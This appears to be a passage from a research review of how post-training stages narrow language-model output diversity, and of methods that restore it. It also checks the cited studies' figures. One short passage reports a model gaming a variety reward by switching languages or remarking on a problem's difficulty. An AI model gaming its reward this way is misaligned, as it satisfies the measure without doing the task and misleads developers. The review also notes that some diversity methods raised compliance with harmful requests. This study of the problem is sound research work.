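Yang and colleagues used a different method to compare post-training with other influences on the branching factor. They varied four factors in Llama models: whether the model was a base or assistant version, its size, its generation (Llama 2 or 3), and the complexity of the prompt, such as the number of worked examples or banned words. For each factor, they averaged the branching factor at every level, took the absolute difference between each pair of levels, and averaged those differences:

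impact of factor D = average of |mean B at level a − mean B at level b| over all pairs of levels

Each factor's share was its impact divided by the sum of the impacts of all four factors. Post-training had the largest share on every task, close to or above 80%.

Because the impact formula averages first, it hides interactions between stages. Applying it to the eight accuracy scores in Yang and colleagues' sampling test of Llama-3-70B gives post-training 39% of the total, temperature 34% and top-p 27%. Yet post-training raised accuracy by only 0.5 points at the most restrictive sampling setting and by 12.4 points at the loosest, so the 39% doesn't describe either case well. The same problem would arise if the formula were applied to branching factors instead of accuracy.

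The absolute value also removes the direction of an effect. Yang and colleagues found that more complex prompts sometimes raised the branching factor instead of lowering it. A factor that raised the branching factor by one in half the cases and lowered it by one in the other half would have an impact of zero.

The percentages also depend on which factors and levels the study includes. A wider range of prompts would probably have increased the share for prompt complexity and reduced that for post-training. Every model used the same sampling settings (T = 1.0 and top-p 0.9), so sampling was not one of the four factors. The post-training factor combined SFT, preference training and the chat format. The result is good evidence that this combination matters more than model size or model generation in these Llama models, but it can't help divide the loss between stages.

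### Data or method?

A stage is a training method applied to particular data, and comparing checkpoints measures their combined effect. Karouzos and colleagues address this by comparing Think and Instruct, which used the same sequence of methods with different data. They mostly say, accurately, that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with data composition, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that data composition determines the collapse.

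The comparison can't separate the effect of Instruct's new examples from the narrowing it inherited from Think, because its 62% after SFT reflects both. Training the base model directly on Instruct's examples would distinguish them. If the resulting model kept much more than 62%, the inherited narrowing would still be lowering Instruct's score. If it kept about 62%, the examples alone would explain the score.

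To separate the effect of the training method from that of the text, a researcher could train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with DPO on a set of preference pairs and the other with SFT on the preferred answers alone. If both copies lost the same amount of output diversity, the content of the preferred answers would be the likelier cause. If the DPO copy lost more, the comparison with rejected answers would be the likelier cause, provided both copies had moved about equally far from the starting checkpoint.

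### Output format or weights?

Think's reasoning step might make its answers more alike, for instance by leading every attempt to the same plan. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning block at the start of each reply, so that the model went straight to its answer. They tried this with all three Think checkpoints on all 15 tasks and concluded that it did not restore diversity on any of them.

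Their scores for the finished model support that conclusion on 12 tasks but not on summarisation.

| Embedding distance | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Average of the other 12 tasks | 0.313 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

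On the three summarisation tasks, suppressing the reasoning doubled the average distance and closed about half the gap to the base model. Much of this change may be a side effect of worse summaries. Without reasoning, the rate at which a judge model chose Think's summaries over the reference summaries fell from 98% to 50% for news and from 38% to 13% for Reddit posts. But the narrowing on these tasks clearly depended partly on whether the model reasoned first.

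The unchanged average for the other tasks also combines increases and decreases. Without reasoning, stories became slightly more varied, from 0.199 to 0.245, while solutions to the HumanEval programming problems became about half as varied, from 0.117 to 0.060.

On most tasks, the narrowing remained when the reasoning was removed, so it is in the weights. The reasoning format could still have contributed during training, because Think learned from millions of examples with reasoning traces, and those traces may have shaped the weights in ways that make answers similar even without them. Yun and colleagues came closer to answering that question in their chat-format experiment by training a second copy of their model without the markers. The equivalent here would be a model trained on Think's final answers with the reasoning removed. Karouzos and colleagues also scored only the final answers,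 so two attempts that reached the same answer by different reasoning count as alike.

### The missing share for sampling

Most of these studies use one sampling setting for every model. Karouzos and colleagues chose T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95, and Zhang and colleagues chose T = 0.7 with no top-p cut-off. A shared setting makes the checkpoints easier to compare, but it leaves no way to tell from the results how much sampling contributed to the loss.

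The Olmo 3 study changed the setting only on the base model, where switching from the recommended setting to the common one lowered embedding distance by 11%. The effect ranged by task from a 10% increase for CNN/DailyMail summaries to a 32% decrease for MBPP, a set of short programming problems. It also varied by measure, with n-gram variety falling by 18% and the entailment score by 3%.

If we count the change of sampling setting as part of the pipeline, the embedding distance fell by 0.251 in total, from 0.368 for the base model at its recommended setting to 0.117 for Think. The change of setting accounts for 18% of this drop if we count it first. Finding its share if we count it last would require sampling Think at the base model's recommended setting.

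Liu's main test has the opposite gap, because it varied the sampling for the Qwen3-14B assistant but not for the base model. The average number of answer groups fell from 9.26 for the base model at T = 1.0 to 2.96 for the assistant at T = 0.7. The lower temperature accounts for 10% of that drop when it is counted last. Calculating its share when it is counted first would require the base model's score at T = 0.7.

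The 18% and 10% come from different models, measures and settings, so averaging them would not give a Shapley value. Each study lacks one cell of a two-by-two table, and filling that cell would require no training.

### A practical protocol

Most of the missing evidence is easy to collect. For Olmo 3, a researcher could take the base model, the three Think checkpoints and the three Instruct checkpoints, and sample each at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, with and without top-p 0.95, and with and without the chat format. With 500 prompts and 16 answers to each, these 56 combinations would require 448,000 answers per task. The results would show how much sampling and format contribute at every checkpoint, and whether their effects shrink as the model's answers become more alike.

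The grid can't separate the effects of the training stages, so that takes a few new training runs. These could use a small model or a fraction of the data, as long as all the runs being compared are scaled down in the same way.

| New training run | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| DPO on the base model | Whether DPO removes more or less variety after SFT |
| Reinforcement learning after that DPO run | The effect of removing SFT |
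| Reinforcement learning straight after SFT | The effect of removing DPO |
| Reinforcement learning on the base model, with Think's prompts and rewards | The last combination needed for Shapley values |
| Instruct's SFT on the base model | Narrowing inherited from Think |
| SFT on the preferred answers from the DPO pairs | Data against method |

The first four runs complete the factorial design for Think, and the last two address the confounds. DPO and reinforcement learning may work poorly on a base model that rarely follows instructions or solves problems, so each run also needs a quality score to distinguish a stage where training failed from one that preserved variety.

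The researcher should choose the main measure and scale before seeing the results, and report the others too. Embedding distance and an entailment-based measure would cover different aspects of meaning. Counts of answer groups need more than ten answers per question when the base model already scores above nine out of ten. If SFT's share is above half on every measure, in both points and logarithms, it is fairly safe to conclude that SFT accounts for most of the loss. If the share changes with the scale, as it does for Olmo 3 Instruct, the researcher should report a range.

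The shares should have confidence intervals, as should the scores. One way to calculate intervals for the shares is to resample the prompts, keeping each prompt's answers from all the models together, and recompute the shares each time. The intervals can be wide. For Zephyr, SFT's 38% share by the single-cluster rate is based on three questions out of eight. If the same three also collapsed after DPO, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 76%. Resampling prompts doesn't measure the variation between training runs, so at least the most important runs need repeating with a different random seed.

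## How much of the lost variety was worth keeping?

When Olmo 3's base model attempts a school maths problem 16 times, about half of its answers are wrong. Training that removes these wrong answers will lower almost any diversity score, but no user would want them back. The drop in diversity between checkpoints therefore reflects both fewer bad answers and a narrower range of good ones, and only the narrower range is plausibly harmful.

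### Variety among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two changes on six tasks where a program can check each answer. For each prompt, they calculated embedding distance over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones, which requires at least two correct answers. On the school maths set GSM8K, the distance over all answers fell by 0.094 between the base model and the finished Instruct model. Over correct answers it fell by 0.061, so about 65% of the fall remains when wrong answers are excluded.

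The table shows Instruct's scores on all six tasks. The fourth column gives the share of the fall that persists, calculated from these averages, and the last column gives the share that Karouzos and colleagues report in their text.

| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share from averages | Share stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
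| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Competition algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| Competition geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The largest disagreement is on MBPP, where the share calculated from Think's averages (65%) is also much higher than the share given in the text. This may be because the base model solves fewer problems, so its correct answers come from a smaller and probably easier set of prompts. A calculation limited to problems both models solved could give a different share. The HumanEval result is uncertain for the same reason. Karouzos and colleagues report the base model's HumanEval success rate as 18% in one table and under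 2% in another, and either rate leaves few correct programs to compare.

The high share on IFEval probably overstates the loss of good answers. The checker tests only whether an answer follows format rules, so a rambling answer can pass. On maths, correct answers had little variety to lose. The base model's correct answers to a GSM8K problem have a Vendi score of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for Think. A score of 1 means no variety.

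Embedding distance can also miss differences in how programs work. Karouzos and colleagues therefore compared the structure of correct programs, using a score that is 0 for identical structures and 1 for completely different ones. On MBPP, the score fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think, but on HumanEval it fell only from 0.59 to 0.53. In their text, they compare Think's HumanEval score with the base model's MBPP score, which makes the narrowing on HumanEval look much larger than it was.

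### Voting and repeated attempts

Variety is useful when someone can sample a model many times. In majority voting, the user draws several answers and keeps the most common one. With 16 answers per problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. Think is still the better choice, because a single answer from it is more reliable than a vote among 16 from the base model.

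Think's score of 93% also left little room to improve, because each model produced at least one correct answer on only 94% to 97% of the problems. The small gain from voting therefore doesn't show that Think had lost anything useful.

Competition algebra allows a fairer test because Think with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero model trained on maths had the same accuracy, about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with seven for Think.

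However, embedding distance doesn't quite measure the variety that helps voting. Suppose two models are each right half the time. The first always answers half of the problems correctly and repeats a single wrong answer on each of the others, so voting changes nothing. The second is right in half of its attempts at every problem, and its errors are scattered over many different answers, so the right answer will usually win the vote. Variety among wrong answers can therefore be useful, even if all the correct attempts use the same method.

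With programs, a user can often run the tests and keep any attempt that passes. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems on the first attempt and Instruct 81.2%, but with 16 attempts Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Instruct's lead at 16 attempts is only about four of the 164 problems. Chen and colleagues' RLVR experiment, in which extra training lowered success over 256 attempts, is stronger evidence that training can remove useful variety.

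Voting can also make a shared mistake more common. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, voting reduced Think's accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute such losses to collapse onto the misconception, but voting also reduced the base model's accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%, so most of the effect was present before post-training.

### Fewer bad answers, or several views in one

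Shypula, Li and colleagues argue that variety matters only among outputs good enough to use. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), they compared base, SFT and preference-trained models from the Llama and Tülu families. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specified a program's input but not what it should do, and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched.

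Preference-trained models scored higher on this quality-adjusted diversity than base or SFT models, but their valid programs were more repetitive than those of SFT models. If one model writes eight valid programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 28 valid programs, of which 14 are different, the second gives the user more distinct working programs even though half of its valid output is repetition. A user who can easily discard failures might still prefer the first model and draw more samples.

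The scores used by Shypula and colleagues also reflect quality as well as variety. Their pairwise score for code counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, so it partly reflects how often programs fail. For stories, they multiplied the dissimilarity of each pair by both stories' quality ratings. If training raises the average rating from 0.5 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the product of the two ratings rises from 0.25 to 0.81. Dissimilarity could then fall by more than two thirds without lowering the score. In their tests, preference training made stories more alike before the quality weighting was applied, but the gain in quality outweighed the loss of variety.

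Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue instead, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, that an assistant may give similar answers because each one already contains several views. They borrow the idea from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which calls a response Overton-pluralistic if it covers all the reasonable answers to a question. One balanced answer given to five people could cover the same range of views as five different one-sided answers.

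One study tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, with five answers to each. On the controversial questions, the average word overlap between answers rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. But the chat model usually presented both sides, while the base model usually answered either yes or no. On the open-ended questions, base-model answers that contained information missing from the chat model's answer tended to be less helpful.

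This is good evidence that repeated sampling can exaggerate a loss of information, but weaker evidence that no worthwhile view disappeared. GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and whether the chat answer covered the base answer, so it may have underrated useful content in an unfamiliar style. Length also accounts for some of the coverage. The chat model's answers to the controversial questions averaged 412 words and the base model's 37, so one chat answer was more than twice as long as five base answers combined.

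The comparison also can't detect a view that the base model never expressed, as Lake and colleagues acknowledge. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking coverage against views that people hold, including uncommon ones that an average score could hide. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes one of the later tests that do this, PluralEval, which extracts opinions from crowd discussions and checks which of them a model's answers express.

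### Stories and contested values

Merging different answers into one doesn't work for every request. A balanced answer can explain two positions on a policy, but someone who asks for a story wants one story, not a summary of five. Removing errors is also a poor justification for losing variety in stories, because a request for a story has no single correct answer.

Olmo 3 Think lost most of the base model's variety on stories and contested values, but a judge model preferred its answers in 97% of comparisons on stories and 94% on contested values, so the training clearly improved something. However, those comparisons rate one answer at a time, so they don't measure repetition across answers. A well-written lighthouse story can satisfy its reader and score well with the judge even if thousands of other readers also got a lighthouse story.

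The quality gain also doesn't show that the narrowing was necessary. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories but won only about half of their comparisons against it. However, none of them had a reward for creative writing. No Olmo 3 checkpoint combined the base model's variety with Think's quality, and Karouzos and colleagues did not test whether different training could produce both.

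For contested values, the entailment score gives some evidence about whether the answers still disagree. A score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications. The score fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a loss of different stances in Instruct. They caution that none of their measures can identify which perspectives disappeared. The amount of variety in a model's wording doesn't show whether it kept every important view.

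*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) proposes defining a meaningful difference separately for each type of task. Model judges that used its task categories had a correlation of 0.93 with human annotators, compared with 0.81 for embeddings and 0.67 for vocabulary measures. The categories also make it possible to increase variety on some tasks without adding it to those where people want the same answer every time.

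### A narrow default and lost steerability

Whether narrowing does harm also depends on whether users can still get a different answer by asking for one. In their October 2026 experiments, Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, where a model nearly always takes one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify one, from steerability loss, where the model no longer adopts another perspective when told to.

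A developer may want a narrow default because many requests leave out context, and a predictable answer is a reasonable starting point. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products but switches when it learns that the user is vegan. If the assistant can't switch, it serves only people who already share its default. Developers want models to refuse some instructions, but that doesn't justify a failure to switch when the default and the requested perspective are both legitimate.

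Most checkpoint studies measure diversity by repeating neutral prompts, so their scores reflect only what a model says by default. Olmo 3 scored low on contested values, but it may still be able to argue for the other views on request. Even then, the default can matter, because many users will never ask for the alternatives.

To separate the two effects, Dierking and colleagues used the 2,953 questions about everyday decisions from their KL penalty experiments, which cover six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. They used SFT to train 12 copies of each model, one towards each end of each dimension. They then tested each copy on new questions in three ways: with a neutral prompt, with an instruction to follow one perspective, and with a request to identify which answer expressed that perspective. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the model succeeded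 for both perspectives.

| Llama-3.1 on new questions | Trained side chosen by default | Steerable | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% |

After SFT, the model chose the trained side almost regardless of the instruction. On most questions where steering failed, the model also could not identify which answer matched the opposing view, so refusal explains only a small part of the loss. Further training on recognition questions alone restored steerability and left the default mostly in place. So, at least in this setting, a model can have a narrow default and still be steerable. The recovery is weaker evidence that lost recognition caused the failure, because the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording and training on one may have carried over to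 the other.

The multiple-choice results also overstate what the model lost, because it could still argue in its own words for a view whose matching option it almost never chose. A judge rated how well its written answers followed an instruction to take the opposing side, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still above neutral.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately made the training signal one-sided, so the near-total loss is not an estimate for released assistants. But default collapse did not require unanimous raters. In RLHF with the weakest KL penalty they tested, the model chose the trained side on 92% of questions when all the labels favoured it, 93% when three quarters did, and 70% when 55% did.

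The link between recognition and steering was less clear in a smaller test with US political survey questions. SFT towards one group's majority positions reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Both scores started much lower than on the cultural questions, so the base model already had trouble matching political positions to the groups that held them.

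## What happens to variety when one stage is changed?

Researchers have tried to make assistants' answers more varied by changing one stage of training, or only the prompt. These attempts also test what causes the narrowing. If two models differ only in how developers ran one stage, and one gives more varied answers, then that stage affects variety. But a change at one stage can make up for variety that another stage removed, so the size of the gain doesn't show how much of the original loss the changed stage caused.

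### Keeping the base model's subject matter through SFT

Springer and colleagues want SFT to change how a model writes without changing what it writes about. Their method, annotation-anchored training, uses short tags that describe a text's topic, characters, location and similar features. In pretraining, the model learns to write the tags for each passage before the passage itself. In SFT, each example consists of a prompt, tags for the answer and then the answer, but the loss excludes the tags. The model therefore learns how to answer given a topic, while its choice of topics stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model samples tags and then writes a story to fit them.

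They pretrained models of three sizes with and without tags, then fine-tuned them on Tülu 3's SFT data. The table gives the average entropy of the labels that a judge model assigned to the models' stories.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored training, no tags when answering | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |
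| Share of the SFT loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

Springer and colleagues emphasise the 85% figure for the largest model. The method avoided less of the loss in the smaller models, and three sizes are too few to show whether it keeps improving with scale. The largest anchored model was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, averaging 62.3% against 62.4% across nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

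The main drawback is that a developer has to pretrain the model with tags. When the researchers applied only the SFT part of the method to an ordinary 1-billion-parameter base model, entropy reached 7.06, a gain over ordinary SFT less than half as large as the full method's. The model also needs the tags when it answers. Without them, the same weights produced stories about as uniform as those from ordinary SFT, so SFT had still narrowed the part of the model that writes answers directly.

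To isolate the effect of the examples, the researchers also fine-tuned 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. After ordinary SFT, models trained on more topics also wrote about more topics. The number of training topics affected anchored models much less. Because the sets were the same size, this is good evidence that a narrow range of examples reduces variety at SFT. None of these models went through preference training or reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show whether the recovered variety would last through those stages.

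### Changing the objective or the pairs in preference training

Soft Preference Learning changes the objective of preference training but not the data. It weights the two parts of the KL penalty separately. A higher ratio between the weights gives more variety, and a ratio of 1 is ordinary DPO.

Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral assistant with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning on the same preference data, and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality, giving nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning did better than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and better than every sampling method they tried on six. On hard school maths problems, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 attempts to match the success rate DPO reached with 128.

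DPO remained better on easy and medium problems. Models trained for more variety were less likely to solve a hard problem on the first attempt. Quality also fell at high ratios, although most answers stayed readable.

The comparison shows that the objective affects variety, but it can't show how much variety DPO had removed. Suppose raters like every answer in the four-answer example equally. At its optimum, DPO then removes no variety, leaving the proportions at 40:30:20:10, or 3.60 effective answers. Soft Preference Learning with a ratio of 2 still adds variety, changing the proportions to 33:28:23:16, or 3.88 effective answers.

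*Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) keeps the DPO objective but changes the preference pairs. Its method, ReDiPO, starts from a model already trained as an assistant. For each of about 5,500 prompts, it samples 16 answers from the assistant and 16 from its base model, and the assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style. After filtering out unsafe and poor answers, ReDiPO pairs answers with similar quality scores and labels one in each pair as preferred, choosing the answer that is less similar to its closest match among all the others.

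The table shows how many of ten answers were meaningfully different, averaged over 100 open-ended prompts from the NoveltyBench benchmark. The last column shows the share of the gap between the assistant and the base model that ReDiPO closed.

| Model | Base | Assistant | Assistant plus ordinary DPO | Assistant plus ReDiPO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 6.00 | 55% |
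| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 7.43 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 7.42 | 62% |

Qwen3-4B recovered the smallest share of its gap, even though its 134% gain is the largest in the paper. The percentage is high because the model started so low; the other two gains were 33% and 44%. The change is still easy to see. When asked ten times for a monster for a game set underground, the original assistant kept producing translucent child spirits, while the ReDiPO model produced ten different kinds of creature.

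The choice of pairs produced most of this gain. When Samuel and colleagues paired Olmo 3's filtered answers at random, the score was 5.76, barely above the assistant's 5.57. DPO can therefore widen a model's output as well as narrow it, depending on the labels. ReDiPO is an extra round at the end of the pipeline and may be restoring variety that SFT removed, so this result doesn't show that the original preference stage caused the loss.

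The ordinary DPO column fits the saturation prediction. An extra round did not reduce the number of distinct answers from Qwen3-4B, which was already the least varied model, but it reduced Llama's by 1.49. However, these are only three models, and they differ in many other ways.

With ReDiPO, Llama's score for following instructions with checkable rules fell from 74% to 68%, and Qwen's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 7.5 to 7.0 out of 10, although the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. Compliance with harmful requests fell slightly in all three models. A rival method that gives more weight to pairs with an unusual preferred answer produced more variety in Qwen3-4B, with 6.83 distinct answers against ReDiPO's 5.88 on the same prompts, but the resulting model complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% for ReDiPO and 4% for the original assistant.

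### Rewarding variety in reinforcement learning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds variety to the reward. Its method, DARLING, samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to decide which ones mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two thirds of its quality score. The other two jokes keep their full scores.

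They trained Llama assistants on 10,000 user prompts with DARLING and with ordinary GRPO, using the same reward model to score quality.

| Distinct answers out of ten | Before | Ordinary GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning for quality alone can make a model's outputs less varied, even when the model has already been through post-training. DARLING also improved quality. The 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard benchmark of assistant answers was 32% before training, 49% after GRPO and 55% after DARLING. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING scored 31% and GRPO 34%, a difference within the margin of error.

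The reward was not the only difference between the two runs. GRPO normally divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, and DARLING omits this step. The ablations give all four combinations for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Distinct answers out of ten | With rescaling | Without rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Quality reward only | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality and variety | 3.35 | 5.49 |

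Dropping the rescaling adds 0.20 distinct answers under the ordinary reward but 2.14 under the combined reward, so the two changes interact strongly. The variety reward alone accounts for less than half of DARLING's advantage over standard GRPO.

The classifier that supplied DARLING's variety reward was trained on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, so DARLING's NoveltyBench results may be inflated. The maths experiments avoid this problem because they count correct answers. Averaged over four competitions, DARLING beat GRPO on Pass@128 by 7.6 points with a 4-billion-parameter model and 10.2 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. It also raised Pass@1 by 3.5 and 1.9 points, respectively.

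A cruder measure of variety worked less well. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences on maths problems, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. Its Pass@1 fell slightly below that of ordinary GRPO.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) proposes MoDA, a method that trains for variety without imposing it on every answer. MoDA adds a line such as "You are role 3" to the prompt. During training, the model answers each prompt in six numbered roles, and each answer earns a reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five. An answer can earn this reward only if it reaches a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. After training, a user can request several roles to get a varied set of answers, or leave the role out to get a normal answer.

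With reasoning turned off, MoDA raised the embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers to new open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482. Part of this gain came from the role prompts themselves. MoDA's distance was 77% higher than the untrained model's with the same role prompts, which implies that the prompts alone roughly doubled the untrained model's distance, to about 0.27.

The average score on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but two multiple-choice tests account for more than four fifths of that rise. With reasoning on, the average rose by only one point, the embedding distance reached 0.909, and the quality of answers on NoveltyBench fell from 4.90 to 3.39. Good answers to one prompt usually share a topic, so a distance that close to 1 may mean that some answers no longer address the prompt. With reasoning off, MoDA raised the distance between proposals for new research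 papers only from 0.155 to 0.176, and their quality fell slightly.

Comparisons between these remedies are unreliable because each team ran the rival methods itself, using models and measures it chose. DivPO, for example, trains on pairs in which the preferred answer is good and unusual and the rejected one is poor and common. It left Qwen3-4B's variety unchanged in Samuel and colleagues' tests and reduced Llama's distinct answers from 5.28 to 4.34 in the DARLING paper's tests. In the MoDA paper's tests, it doubled Qwen3-8B's embedding distance, a larger gain than DARLING produced.

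### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt, not the model's weights. The prompt asks for several responses, say five, with a probability for each, and it can require every probability to be below 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that a narrowed model still has a typical reply to each kind of request, but that when the request is for a distribution, the typical reply is a varied set. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large pretraining corpus.

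This prompt kept about 67% of the base model's diversity in Tülu 3 70B's poems, compared with 24% for direct requests. Across the models tested, it increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. People also noticed the difference when they rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
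| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, just asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain in variety. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities mattered more. The prompt lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. A version that asked the model to reason first avoided this loss in larger models and improved their writing.

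The diversity scores may overstate how many different answers verbalized sampling recovers. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers by making six requests for five answers each. If a model gave the same five unrelated poems every time, 83% of the pairs would still be different poems, so the average distance would remain high. The factual tests are better evidence of a wider range, because the researchers counted how many of the valid answers appeared in 100 samples. Verbalized sampling covered more of them than direct prompting, and nearly all its answers were still correct.

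### Is the missing variety hidden or erased?

Lost variety is erased if no practical prompt can bring it back, and otherwise only hidden. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from Olmo 3 that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". They tested this by suppressing the model's reasoning, which left the average variety unchanged on most tasks. They did not try asking for several answers at once. Zhang and colleagues did, using verbalized sampling, and recovered a good deal of variety, at least for poems from a different model. The claim is more defensible if it means that prompting can't restore everything, since verbalized sampling still left Tülu 3 with a third less variety than its base model.

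The Tülu 3 results also suggest that whether lost variety is hidden or erased depends on the stage. DPO hardly changed the variety of poems when the prompt asked for poems with their probabilities, so most of the variety it removed from direct requests was hidden. Some of the variety lost at SFT did not return even with that prompt. It may have been erased, or some of it may have been unwanted off-topic text from the base model.

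Springer and colleagues found a similar limit in the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 assistants. They asked the models to brainstorm ideas before writing, or to write several different stories in one reply. Neither prompt asked for probabilities. Asking for several stories in one reply gave more variety than a direct request, but neither approach matched the variety of the base models.

ReDiPO offers indirect evidence that much of the variety is hidden. It needed at most about five hours of training on one graphics processor, and it worked on prompts outside its training set. The model is unlikely to have learned its new monsters or combat sports from so little data. It could probably already produce them, and the training made them more likely. A loss of variety can therefore be in the weights, as Karouzos and colleagues argue, and still take little training to reverse.

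### When other stages narrow the output again

Fixing one stage leaves the effects of the others in place, so the more stages contribute to the narrowing, the less a developer gains by fixing any one of them. In the earlier example with sharpening stages of equal strength, removing one of three stages recovers 39% of the lost effective answers, while removing one of five recovers only 18%.

Later stages can undo an earlier gain in diversity. In Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO and reinforcement learning removed all the diversity that SFT had restored. Karouzos and colleagues infer that better data can delay the narrowing without changing the end result, and that developers would also need to change the training objective. Samuel and colleagues also note that fixing SFT does not prevent further losses in preference training. Annotation-anchored training would face the same risk, since ordinary GRPO more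 than halved the number of distinct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant.

Restoring variety at the end of the pipeline avoids this problem and can also make up for losses at earlier stages. ReDiPO, DARLING and MoDA all start from models that have already been through post-training. Their gains in variety could still disappear if the developer later trained the model again for quality alone.

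Some researchers have combined methods for restoring variety, though not across all the main stages. Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling and a higher temperature worked better together than either did alone. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, come closest to combining methods in training. They first train a base model further on 18 million tokens of fiction. To restore its ability to follow instructions, they add a scaled-down version of the difference in weights between the released assistant and its base model. Scaling down the difference weakens the combined effect of SFT and preference training. They then use reinforcement learning to reward sets of stories that vary in genre, style, tone and names, provided each story meets a quality threshold.

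In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, this method raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, without lowering overall quality. Embedding distance also improved, although it was not part of the reward. Because the method doesn't fix SFT and preference training separately, the tests can't show how much fixing one would add to fixing the other. None of these studies has tested fixes to SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning in combination.

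Even a combined repair may protect only the kinds of variety that its developers measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop, found that variety in stories' emotional arcs and types of opening, which standard scores can miss, still collapsed in models trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training exploits and amplifies preferences that are only implicit in the reward. For example, if a reward model gives slightly higher scores to hopeful endings, a model could vary its settings, names and genres to earn the diversity reward and still end every story hopefully. A convincing test of any of these remedies would therefore also measure variety in features of the writing that the remedy's reward does not cover.
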